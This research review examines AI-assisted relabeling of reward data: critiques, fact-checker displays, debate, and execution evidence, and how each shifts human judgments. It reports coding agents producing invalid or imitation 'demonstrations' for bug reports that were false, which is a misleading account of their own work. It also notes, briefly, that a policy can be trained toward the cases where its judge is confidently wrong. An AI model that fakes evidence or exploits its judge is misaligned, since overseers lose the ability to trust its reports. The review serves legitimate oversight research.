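| Answers reviewed | Reviewer sees no critique | Reviewer sees the critique |
|---|---|---|
| "Flawless" answers, whether or not the critic would flag them | 6% | Not measured |
| "Flawless" answers that the critic flagged | Not measured | 24% |

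Let *x* be the percentage of flagged answers that reviewers would have downgraded without seeing the critique. Selection then accounts for *x* − 6 of the 18 points of difference, and the critique for the other 24 − *x*. If the critic flags a fraction *s* of all the "flawless" answers, *x* can't exceed 6/*s*, because unassisted reviewers downgrade only 6% of all such answers. If the critic flagged half of them, *x* would be at most 12, and the critique would account for at least 12 of the 18 points. If it flagged a quarter, *x* could be as high as 24, and the critique might have contributed nothing. McAleese and colleagues do not report *s*.

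A hundred reviews of flagged answers with critiques produced 24 downgrades, compared with 6 from a hundred ordinary second readings. This comparison is enough for developers who only want more corrections per hour. Developers deciding whether to show labelers the critiques, or only use them to pick which answers to review, also need to separate the effect of reading critiques from the effect of reviewing flagged answers.

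A downgrade may also be wrong, and the researchers had no independent standard to check it against. Suppose reviewers accept 80% of the true flags and 20% of the false ones, as in the invented example. If about 7 of 100 flagged answers had a serious flaw, reviewers would downgrade 24, and 19 of those downgrades would be mistakes. If they accepted only 5% of false flags instead, the same 24 downgrades would mean that about 25 of the 100 answers had a serious flaw, and only 4 downgrades would be mistakes. The second case is probably closer to the truth, since a problem had to lower the rating *substantially* to count. But the 24% figure fits both cases, and telling them apart would require controls with known answers.

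### When the label is a choice between two answers

The evidence so far concerns judgments of single answers. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, where the results are much weaker.

Saunders and colleagues first tried giving labelers critiques while they compared two answers. The labelers worked faster, but model-written critiques improved their accuracy only slightly, and that gain could have been chance. Human-written critiques improved accuracy significantly, so critiques can help labelers compare answers. Detecting these effects took so much labeling that the researchers stopped using comparisons and instead counted the criticisms labelers found.

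The test measured accuracy as agreement with a group of five unassisted labelers. It could show a reduction in random error, but if a critique revealed a flaw that all five had missed, an assisted labeler who then chose the better answer would have counted as wrong.

McAleese and colleagues avoided this problem by using programming tasks with test suites. For each task, they paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Showing them a critique of each solution made no significant difference. The researchers suspect the critic was at a disadvantage because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to find correct solutions to such hard tasks but took only one critique per solution. The critic was also an early version without the search step.

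Some arithmetic helps explain why comparisons are a harder test. Suppose one answer is flawed and the other is sound. A labeler marks down the flawed answer with probability *q* and the sound one with probability *g*, independently, then chooses the answer that was not marked down and guesses if there is no difference. The probability of choosing correctly is

½ + (*q* − *g*) / 2.

If critiques raise *q* from 27% to 45%, as they did for hidden flaws in summaries, and *g* stays the same, accuracy rises by only 9 points. If false flags and nitpicks also raise *g* by 10 points, accuracy rises by 4 points. Reliably detecting a 4-point rise would take about 2,300 comparisons in each group if labelers started at around 60% accuracy. In many real pairs, both answers have flaws, and listing more minor complaints about each does little to show which is worse.

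*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) had 32 annotators answer difficult multiple-choice exam questions and checked their answers against the answer keys. The annotators worked under four conditions: alone, with two AI-written solutions, with two AI critiques of those solutions as well, and with critiques of the critiques added. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three combinations of exam and model.

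| Exam and model | Alone | With solutions | With critiques | With critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the solutions. Adding critiques raised accuracy by another 2 to 8 points. The further layer lowered it by 2 to 5 points. In mathematics with the larger model, that loss was greater than the gain from critiques. The percentages imply 64 questions per exam, so the gains from critiques amount to one, two and five questions. These gains are too small to establish an effect in any single row, though accuracy rose in all three.

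### Do critiques add to the labeler's own search or replace it?

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment suggesting that labelers search less hard when they have a critique, so they may miss errors they would have found alone. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers, nearly all of them working professionals. Developers worked alone on a third of the reviews and started from a GPT-4 review on another third. On the rest, they started from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as automatically generated.

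With GPT-4's review, developers reported an average of 11.8 problems, compared with 7.7 when they worked alone. But they found a median of 50% of the planted problems in both conditions. Two outside developers rated the additional problems from GPT-4 as less serious than the planted ones, with an average severity of 1.6 out of 3 compared with 2.2.

GPT-4's reviews pointed out 42% of the planted problems on average. If GPT-4 and the developers had missed problems independently, together they would have found about 71%. One explanation for the shortfall is that GPT-4 caught only what developers would have found anyway. The other is that developers searched less once they had a review. The locations of their comments support the second explanation. Developers who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for those working alone, and concentrated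 on places the review had already mentioned.

However, the experiment was small. The best estimate is that GPT-4's review had no effect on the odds of finding a planted problem, but the 95% interval runs from halving those odds to doubling them.

Developers who received the complete list readily accepted correct critiques, keeping nearly all of them. They saved no time because they still had to check each item against the code. These results suggest that a better critic will almost directly increase the number of errors found, while labelers add less and less to its list.

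Saunders and colleagues report a similar pattern. Assisted labelers adopted about as many of the model's critiques as unassisted labelers found in total, but their own total was only about 50% higher. They must therefore have written roughly half as many critiques themselves as unassisted labelers did. Some of this drop is harmless, since labelers don't need to write down a point the model has already made.

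A second look also helps without a critique, so comparing an assisted second look with the first label overstates the critique's effect. When Riley and colleagues had translators revise their own earlier marks without AI, the translators deleted about a tenth of the marks and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number in Chinese–English and 41% in English–German. A fair test of critiques in relabeling should therefore include a group that takes a second look without them.

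Translators in the same study also revised marks made by GPT-4 or a fine-tuned version of Gemini 1.0 Pro. These systems had marked far fewer errors than people did on a first pass. The translators added many more and ended up with roughly as many marks as they would have made from scratch. But in nearly every comparison, the revised marks agreed better with human marks that had been carefully re-annotated, and the work took 2% to 12% less time.

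### What stronger critics change

None of the later studies repeats either OpenAI experiment with a current critic and human labelers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in scale and in the models used. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. The assistance consisted of candidate answers with short reasons, or of a task divided into parts, most of which the model had usually filled in. It did not include critiques.

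The majority answer of three people was correct 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with divided tasks. These small overall changes combine two larger, opposite ones. On questions that the assisting model answered correctly by itself, people did 7 to 12 points better with its help. On questions that it got wrong, their accuracy fell from about 36% to 21%, a sign of over-reliance. The researchers caution that these comparisons are observational. Still, relabeling is meant to correct a model's errors, so lower accuracy on those questions would be a serious problem even if average accuracy held steady.

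AI critics have improved. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven that all of them missed were omissions. In the 2022 experiment, labelers with help found only 45% of the hidden flaws, although the two tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Litvak did not measure false positives, so it is unclear how many spurious comments a labeler would have to read to find the 93 real errors. In Mahmud's hardware tests, which did measure false positives, Claude Haiku 5.5 had high recall and very few false positives.

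If labelers accept correct flags as readily as the developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues did, they should gain considerably more from current critics than the 18 points measured in 2022, at least for flaws that can be pointed out in one place. Testing this properly requires a standard that the critic hasn't influenced. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labeled texts on subjective questions, some of them with a language model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make workers faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers scored models against the assisted labels, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels. A critic scored against labels it helped to produce could also look much better without having found any more errors.

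## Should labelers see the assistant's verdict or only its evidence?

AI advice influences labelers whether or not it is correct. Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong, so the labeler does worse than they would alone. Under-reliance means ignoring the assistant when it is right. The invented example of 1,000 approved answers shows how each changes a set of labels. Before the relabeling round, 200 of the labels were wrong, and the critic then raised 120 true flags and 120 false ones.

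| Labelers | True flags accepted | False flags accepted | Old errors left | New errors added | Wrong labels afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | 80% | 20% | 104 | 24 | 128 |
| Under-reliant | 40% | 10% | 152 | 12 | 164 |
| Over-reliant | 95% | 60% | 86 | 72 | 158 |

The under-reliant and over-reliant labelers end up with similar total numbers of errors, but of different kinds. Under-reliant labelers mostly leave old mistakes uncorrected, while over-reliant labelers correct more of them but add 72 new ones, all from the same critic. Adding more labelers doesn't help much, because people who have read the same mistaken critique tend to make the same mistake.

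Developers can influence this by choosing what to show labelers. For example, an AI fact-checker produces search results, selected quotations, an argument based on them and then a verdict. Developers can show labelers all of these or only the earlier outputs.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared these options on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three raters trained in fact-checking had judged each sentence, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as correct.

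The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fine-tuned for the task. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted relevant passages word for word, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the majority verdict of the rest. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of those remaining runs that agreed with the majority.

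The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Crowdworkers without help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the crowdworkers' majority was right on 71.3%. Using the crowdworkers' majority on these 280 sentences and the AI's verdict on the other 1,638, a method called confidence-based hybridization, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 0.62 cut-off on the same data they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be a little smaller on new data.

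This kind of routing cannot fix mistakes the AI makes with confidence. The reported accuracies imply that the AI got about 236 sentences wrong, including about 125 of the 1,638 that no person would review.

The researchers then tested whether the AI could still help people on the sentences it was unsure about. They assigned a separate group of about 72 raters to each of ten conditions, one without assistance and nine with different displays. One display showed only search queries and results, and another added the selected quotations. Others included various combinations of the reasoning, the verdict and the confidence score. The last showed two complete reports, one with the case for the sentence's accuracy and one with the case against it. The researchers warned everyone who had assistance that it could be misleading.

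Accuracy rose significantly only when raters saw search results with selected evidence, reaching 73.3%. The paper reports accuracy without help as 69.3% in a chart and 67.3% in the statistical appendix. The lower figure fits the breakdown by whether the AI was right, so the gain was probably 6 points rather than 4.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
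|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% in the last row is calculated from the other two figures in that row. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Showing the overall verdict with only a confidence score also caused significant over-reliance. With the verdict alone, the drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong was smaller and could have been chance. Search results without selected quotations made little difference whether the AI was right or wrong, and so did the two opposed reports, perhaps because raters ignored them.

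Majority voting would widen the gap between the displays. If raters made mistakes independently, the majority of five would be right 41% of the time when each rater was right 45% of the time, and 75% of the time when each was right 64% of the time.

One likely reason evidence did no harm is that a wrong verdict can rest on good sources. The AI may find the right page but misread it, and a rater who reads the quotation can still reach the correct answer. Jain and colleagues note that they sorted cases by the AI's final verdict, not by the quality of its evidence. Choosing which passages to quote also involves judgment, and the study doesn't show how raters respond when the selection is one-sided.

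There is strong statistical evidence (p < 0.001) that people over-rely on the assistant when they see its reasoning and verdicts as well as its evidence. The benefit of showing only its evidence is less certain. The p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after the usual correction for nine comparisons, and overall accuracy was not significantly higher than with the reasoning and verdicts added.

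The table also suggests when a verdict would be worth showing. If the AI is right on a share *a* of the sentences, a single rater's expected accuracy, in percent, is

79.3·*a* + 64·(1 − *a*) with evidence alone, and

86·*a* + 45·(1 − *a*) with reasoning and verdicts as well.

The fuller display does better once *a* exceeds about 74%, but above about 76% the AI alone does better than a rater with either display. Showing the verdict is therefore the best choice only in the narrow range between those values. This assumes that people respond to confident verdicts as they do to unsure ones. The results of a later round of the study were consistent with this. Sending people sentences on which the AI's confidence was above 0.75 was never the best choice, whichever display they saw.

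### What happened when raters gained practice

The researchers ran the evidence display again to collect enough ratings for majority voting. This time, individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 uncertain sentences, and their majority vote was right on 84.5%. Combining the majority votes with the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences gave the study's highest overall accuracy, 91.3%. However, people who had taken part before could join this run, while the 89.3% for unassisted raters came from the first wave, so practice could explain some of the 2-point difference.

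A third wave allowed a fairer comparison because all conditions ran at the same time and used the same pool of raters, who were by then more experienced. Unassisted individual raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on the full set. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, about as often as less experienced raters with evidence. Evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

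| Who judged the uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| First-wave raters, unassisted | 89.3% |
| Follow-up raters, with evidence | 91.3% |
| Third-wave raters, unassisted | 90.3% |
| Third-wave raters, with evidence | 90.5% |
| Third-wave raters, with everything shown | 88.9% |

Labelers who work on a reward refresh for weeks are probably more like the third wave than the first. For them, the study gives little reason to expect much help from this fact-checker's evidence and some reason to expect harm from its verdicts. A stronger assistant might still find sources that experienced people miss. Measuring the assistant's effect only at the start of a project would not be enough, since practice changed that effect during the study.

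Every form of assistance also made raters slower, and search results alone slowed them most. In a separate test, the researchers doubled the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% right. The bonus seemed to help unassisted raters on sentences the AI got wrong, where accuracy rose from 61% to 67%. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them despite the bonus.

### When people give the AI too little weight

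Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found what looks like the opposite problem in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw a probability from GPT-4o, which had no web access, and a link to a Google search, but no reasons or sources from the AI. They earned money for correct answers and learned the right answer after each statement.

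In the first stage, 1,501 people were right 73.5% of the time on average, and following the AI every time would have given 73.3%. The averages are close because people did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, which favors neither answer, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better by following it.

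Agarwal and colleagues trace this under-response mainly to overconfidence. Of the statements that participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false. In the researchers' statistical model, participants gave the AI's probability about the right weight but gave too much weight to what they had found themselves. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%, but this had only a small effect on the quality of their information.

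A second stage with new participants compared several ways of dividing the work.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Once the AI decided the confident cases, showing people its probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from nothing.

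The two studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because they use different baselines. Jain and colleagues compare assisted people with people working alone, and call it over-reliance when the assisted people do worse. Agarwal and colleagues use the term under-response for people who do worse than they would by following the AI. DeepMind's raters also under-responded by this second standard, since they were still less accurate than the AI alone when they judged all 1,918 sentences with assistance. A rater who gives every verdict the same moderate weight would make both errors, following too many doubtful verdicts and overruling too many reliable ones.

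In both studies, the AI's opinion added little when the AI was unsure. DeepMind also offered people the evidence behind that opinion, while the economists gave them only a probability. The economists' finding that assistance hardly helps therefore applies to a probability shown without evidence.

The form of the advice may explain some of the remaining difference. A number comes with no evidence to check and no argument, whereas DeepMind's fuller reports included sources and reasoning based on them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's raters also over-relied on a verdict shown with only a confidence score, the display closest to the one in the economists' experiment. Feedback could also matter, because participants who learn the right answer after every statement can see how often the AI fails, while labelers in a relabeling round usually can't. Neither study isolated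 these differences.

Stronger models may reduce the value of asking people. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, assuming people responded to its probabilities in the same way. The best policy would send far fewer statements to people and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

That result should be applied to reward data with caution, because it counts every mistake equally and relies on the AI's confidence being accurate for the statements being judged. Training can concentrate the policy's answers where the judge is confidently wrong, as happened with the near-miss checker that Egashira and colleagues built. If developers let a confident critic correct labels automatically, they should therefore have people recheck a random sample of those corrections without seeing the critic's opinion.

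### How suggestions change a whole set of labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* shows how much suggestions can change labels on a subjective task. Five crowdworkers labeled each of 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes. Without suggestions, their majority votes included an average of 40% of the labels GPT-4 proposed. When workers saw the proposals, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the proposals were presented. If the assisted workers kept every proposal an unassisted majority would have chosen, they also accepted roughly 70% to 80% of those it would have rejected.

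GPT-4's suggestions also changed which themes appeared common, so someone studying the labels would have drawn a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated. Without the suggestions, the majority applied the label for basing vaccine decisions on data to four excerpts. With them, the majority applied it to 19, making reliance on data one of the more common motives in the set.

Labels produced this way flatter the model that suggested them, because evaluating it against them partly compares the model with itself. Suppose the model agrees with independent labels a share *u* of the time, and a labeler who would otherwise have disagreed adopts its suggestion with probability *c*. Its measured agreement is then

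*u* + *c*·(1 − *u*).

With *c* = 0.7, a model that agrees with independent labels 50% of the time appears to agree 85% of the time, and one that agrees 90% of the time appears to agree 97%. The 40-point difference between the models shrinks to 12 points, so assisted labels also make it harder to tell a good model from a mediocre one.

The experiment shows the same effect. GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 against independent labels to 0.79 against labels made with its own suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Agreement among workers also became less informative. Without suggestions, the five workers unanimously chose only 8% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. When those labels were highlighted in advance, they unanimously chose 38%. A team that uses agreement as a quality check could mistake this shared influence for better labeling.

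These labels depend on interpretation, so nobody can say how many of the changes were mistakes. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with known answers. The researchers showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. They had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors.

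How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Only 21% gave the right answer when shown a correct suggestion that took specialised knowledge to verify, though the experiment included just one such case. Both results matter for subtle errors, because a labeler who doesn't understand the point at issue can neither reject a bad suggestion nor confirm a good one. However, every group saw suggestions, so the experiment can't separate the mistakes they caused from those people would have made anyway.

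Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others, so they missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared after controlling for participants' characteristics. Asking labelers for a written reason only when they disagree with the critic could similarly push them towards agreement. Asking for a reason in both cases would make the effort more equal.

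Attitudes to AI had more effect than a bonus for the best 10%, which made no clear difference. People with a more favorable view of AI missed more errors. Sceptics wrongly rejected more correct suggestions but were more accurate overall. However, four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, which favored the sceptics. They might do worse with a critic that is nearly always right.

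### Judging first, opposed arguments and hidden verdicts

One remedy is to have labelers judge an answer before they see any advice, as the medical experts in Cecil and Freedman's study did. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues suggesting that this can reduce over-reliance. The first judgment also gives developers an independent label for evaluating the critic. On controls, comparing the two judgments shows how often advice corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. But labelers may then defend their first answer, especially if people already put too much weight on their own findings.

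Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested the effect of AI advice given after people had made a first judgment. Participants, who were told not to consult outside sources, chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, such as nuclear fusion or supersonic aircraft. One group then read a three-round debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in at most 100 words per turn. Another group questioned a single AI advocate assigned to defend one of the two statements. Everyone then chose again.

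| Advice after the first answer | Right at first | Right afterward | Wrong → right | Right → wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed advocates | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 53 of 92 (57.6%) | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| One advocate | 41 of 80 (51.3%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%) | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

The debate mostly moved people toward the right answer. The single advocate changed about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Everyone had answered first, so committing to an answer was not enough to protect people from a one-sided argument. It may still have helped a little, but we can't tell because the experiment had no group that skipped the first answer.

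Labelers faced a harder test with the single advocate than they would with most critics, because the researchers had it defend false statements as well as true ones. A critic that is right nine times out of ten will usually push labelers toward the correct judgment. It does harm when it is wrong, because labelers then hear only arguments for the wrong judgment.

The 16-point gain from debate is probably an overestimate. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before a group discussion, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. Across all three groups, 48% of the 324 people were right before the debate and 59% afterward. The discussions that followed produced no reliable further gain. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts verify them.

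Opposed arguments did not help DeepMind's raters, who were right 64.9% of the time when they saw two conflicting reports, slightly less often than raters without assistance. The reports had about twice as much text as the next-longest display and did not respond to each other. The AI that wrote them had not been trained to argue for both sides. DeepMind's raters could also look things up, while participants in the later study had only the arguments. Labelers who can check sources may therefore gain less from a debate than the later results suggest.

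Opposed arguments suit labels that compare two answers, since each advocate can defend one of them. But the labeler always reads one argument for the worse answer, and reading both sides takes longer than reading a single critique. Replacing the labeler with a weaker AI judge is risky. Of five commercial models that judged the debates without any instruction about what to believe, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could have been chance.

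The evidence for hiding the verdict is most direct when labelers are inexperienced and the AI is unsure. Hiding it is easier with a fact-checker than with a critic, because a critique that names a flaw already gives a verdict. Developers could reduce a critique to the passage in question and a relevant source or, for code, an input to run, and leave the labeler to decide whether there is a problem. CriticGPT's false flags would probably be less persuasive in this form, since the labeler would see no argument for them.

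Some labelers who see only the evidence will not understand it. The people who caught only 31% of rule-based errors had the table and the rules in front of them, so more raw evidence might not have helped. A reasonable compromise is to record an unaided judgment, then show the evidence, and reveal the critic's reasoning only if the labeler still disagrees with the critic. No one has tested this sequence in a relabeling round. DeepMind's researchers tried a simpler mixture, showing evidence alone for sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest and fuller reports where it was higher, and found no improvement over using a single display.

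## What do execution results add, and what do they miss?

When the answer is a program, developers can run it and give labelers the results as evidence. The simplest result is a list of the tests it passed and failed. If it crashed, an error trace shows the line where it stopped and the calls that led there. Developers can also show its outputs on new inputs. When a critic has claimed a bug, developers can attach an input or short script that makes the bug happen.

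A single run can prove that a program has a flaw if the task allows the input and the program's behavior violates the task's requirements. No number of successful runs can prove that a typical program has no flaws, since another input might still break it. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to bug reports in *AnyPoC*, where a valid demonstration shows that a report is true, but failing to produce one doesn't show that it is false.

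### A path check that passes ordinary tests

The function from OpenAI's CriticGPT sample refuses any path that doesn't start with "/safedir". A labeler would probably test it on one file inside the directory and one somewhere else, and it handles both correctly. CriticGPT's warning suggests two more tests, one with a similarly named directory and one with a symlink, which is an entry in one directory that points to a file in another.

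| Requested path | What the task requires | What the function does |
|---|---|---|
| /safedir/notes.txt | Open | Opens |
| /etc/passwd | Refuse | Refuses |
| /safedir_other/notes.txt | Refuse | Opens |
| /safedir/link, a symlink to /etc/passwd | Refuse | Opens |

The last row assumes that the function doesn't follow symlinks before checking the path. The third row alone shows that the function is wrong, because it opened a file outside "/safedir", which the task ruled out. With that result, the labeler no longer has to decide how far to trust the critic.

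The test can mislead if nobody creates the file in "/safedir_other" first. The path gets through the check, but the function then stops with a "file not found" error. If the test counts any error as a refusal, it will pass, and the labeler will wrongly conclude that the critic flagged a nonexistent bug.

The same tests can check the critic's proposed repair, which was to compare the directories the two paths have in common. The repair blocks "/safedir_other" but still lets the symlink through, unless the code also works out where the link leads. Running the code can't settle some other complaints. For example, CriticGPT objected that the function opens files only for reading. A run would confirm that it does, but wouldn't show whether that is a flaw.

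Someone also has to think of an input that triggers the bug. The contractors in the study by McAleese and colleagues could run code and still missed many planted bugs, so requiring labelers to execute code, as Skywork does, is not enough. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) found that the best early reasoning models could solve nearly half of a set of programming problems but were much worse at finding an input that broke a subtly wrong solution, even when they could run code.

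### Demonstrations that demonstrate nothing

Newer coding agents readily produce demonstrations of reported bugs, but many of these demonstrations are worthless. Zhao and colleagues gave agents 192 bug reports about seven large software projects, including Chromium and SQLite, and asked for a working demonstration of each bug or a statement that none was possible. Half the reports came from the researchers' own bug finder. Their system, AnyPoC, had already rejected the false reports in that half, which gave it an advantage. The other half is a fairer test. It contains 48 reports from outside users that the software's developers had confirmed and 48 that they had rejected. The researchers checked every demonstration by hand.

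| Agent | True reports with a working demonstration | True reports with an invalid one | False reports with a supposed demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 17 of 48 | 29 of 48 | 45 of 48 |
| AnyPoC, same model | 24 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 24 of 48 | 17 of 48 | 40 of 48 |
| AnyPoC, same model | 26 of 48 | 1 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Claude Code alone supplied a demonstration for 46 of the 48 true bug reports and 45 of the 48 false ones, so having a demonstration was almost no help in telling whether the bug was real. Some of the invalid demonstrations were separate programs that imitated the software without running it. Others relied on an unrealistic setup or ended in an unrelated error.

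AnyPoC first checks a bug report's claims against the code. If an agent then produces a demonstration, a second agent reruns it in a fresh workspace without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and relies on its own results. These checks roughly doubled the average cost per report, from $2.42 to $5.02 with Claude Code and from $1.26 to $2.61 with Codex. They also left 22 to 24 of the 48 true reports without a working demonstration. Developers who treated a missing demonstration as proof that a report was false would have dismissed about half of the real bugs.

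For relabeling, it makes sense to rerun a critic's demonstration independently before a labeler sees it. If the rerun fails, the critique is unproven, but the labeler still has to judge it on its merits.

### Giving AI judges search and code execution

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this kind of evidence helps language models judge which of two answers is better. For each pair, a model first decided which tools might help. The tools then checked facts by web search, ran code or verified calculations, and a model read the results before choosing an answer. If no tool seemed useful, the system kept an ordinary AI annotator's choice.

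The table shows how often the annotator picked the better answer. The annotator without tools was GPT-4o with a detailed prompt instructing it to write its own answer for comparison.

| Pairs of answers | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| 310 competition programming problems | 38% | 72% |
| 100 long factual answers | 78% | 80% |
| 483 mathematics problems from RewardMATH | 88% | 93% |

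In the programming comparisons, execution corrected a systematic error. Each pair contained a correct reference solution and a failed attempt by GPT-4, and all the annotators without tools did worse than chance because they tended to prefer the failed attempt. Findeis and colleagues suggest that this happened because models favor text like their own.

On factual answers, a better prompt provided much of the same benefit as the tools. The researchers inserted one to three errors into one answer of each pair. With a one-line prompt, GPT-4o found the better answer 63% of the time, and adding the tools raised this to 81%. A detailed prompt reached 78% without any tools. Three human annotators were right about 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie. They did not see the tools' findings, so we can't tell from this study how much those findings would help people.

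In mathematics, tools helped on RewardMATH but not on 116 school-level problems that GPT-4o had previously got wrong. On those problems, the detailed prompt alone beat every version with tools, which were right only about 56% of the time. On easy programming tasks, where GPT-4-class annotators already scored above 97%, adding tools lowered scores by up to 9 points, perhaps because running the code introduced new errors.

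The tool steps also used most of the computation in the experiments, and Findeis and colleagues recommend weighing any gain against the extra cost and complexity. Giving GPT-4o search and a code interpreter without the fixed sequence of steps brought no notable improvement. These models are old, and current ones probably need less guidance. But the large gains on hard code and losses on easy code are a reason to run checks selectively.

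People use execution results on BigCodeArena, a public site where visitors try out two programs and vote for one. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared about 4,700 of these votes with the choices of 15 AI judges. Thirteen of the judges agreed with voters more often when shown outputs and screenshots. GPT-4o's agreement, for example, rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, while InternVL3-78B's fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. Every vote came from a session where the code had run, so there is no comparison group of people who only read the code. Agreement with voters is also a weak test for subtle errors, because someone trying out a file viewer would be satisfied with it despite the faulty path check.

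### When the tests are at fault

When a program fails a test, either the program or the test may be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, until recently a standard benchmark for coding models, shows how often the test can be wrong. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem report in an open-source Python project. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests, which check that the problem is gone and that the rest of the software still works.

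OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct repair didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so valid repairs crashed before the test began. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the task description hadn't asked for. For example, one task described one missing solution to an equation, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three separate problems.

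The audit targeted tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks have no flaws, the 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of all 500. The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Three developers had reviewed every task before release, so tests that look reasonable to a reviewer can still reject correct work.

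An error trace is more useful to a labeler than a bare "failed". In the first example, the trace shows that Python can't import "get_annotation". A labeler who checks this against the task can see that the program never needed a function of that name.

Tests that are too lenient are harder to notice because they produce no error message. OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Engineers in that audit identified tests that let incomplete repairs pass as the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, put the figure at 4.1%. This was the largest difference between the two reviews.

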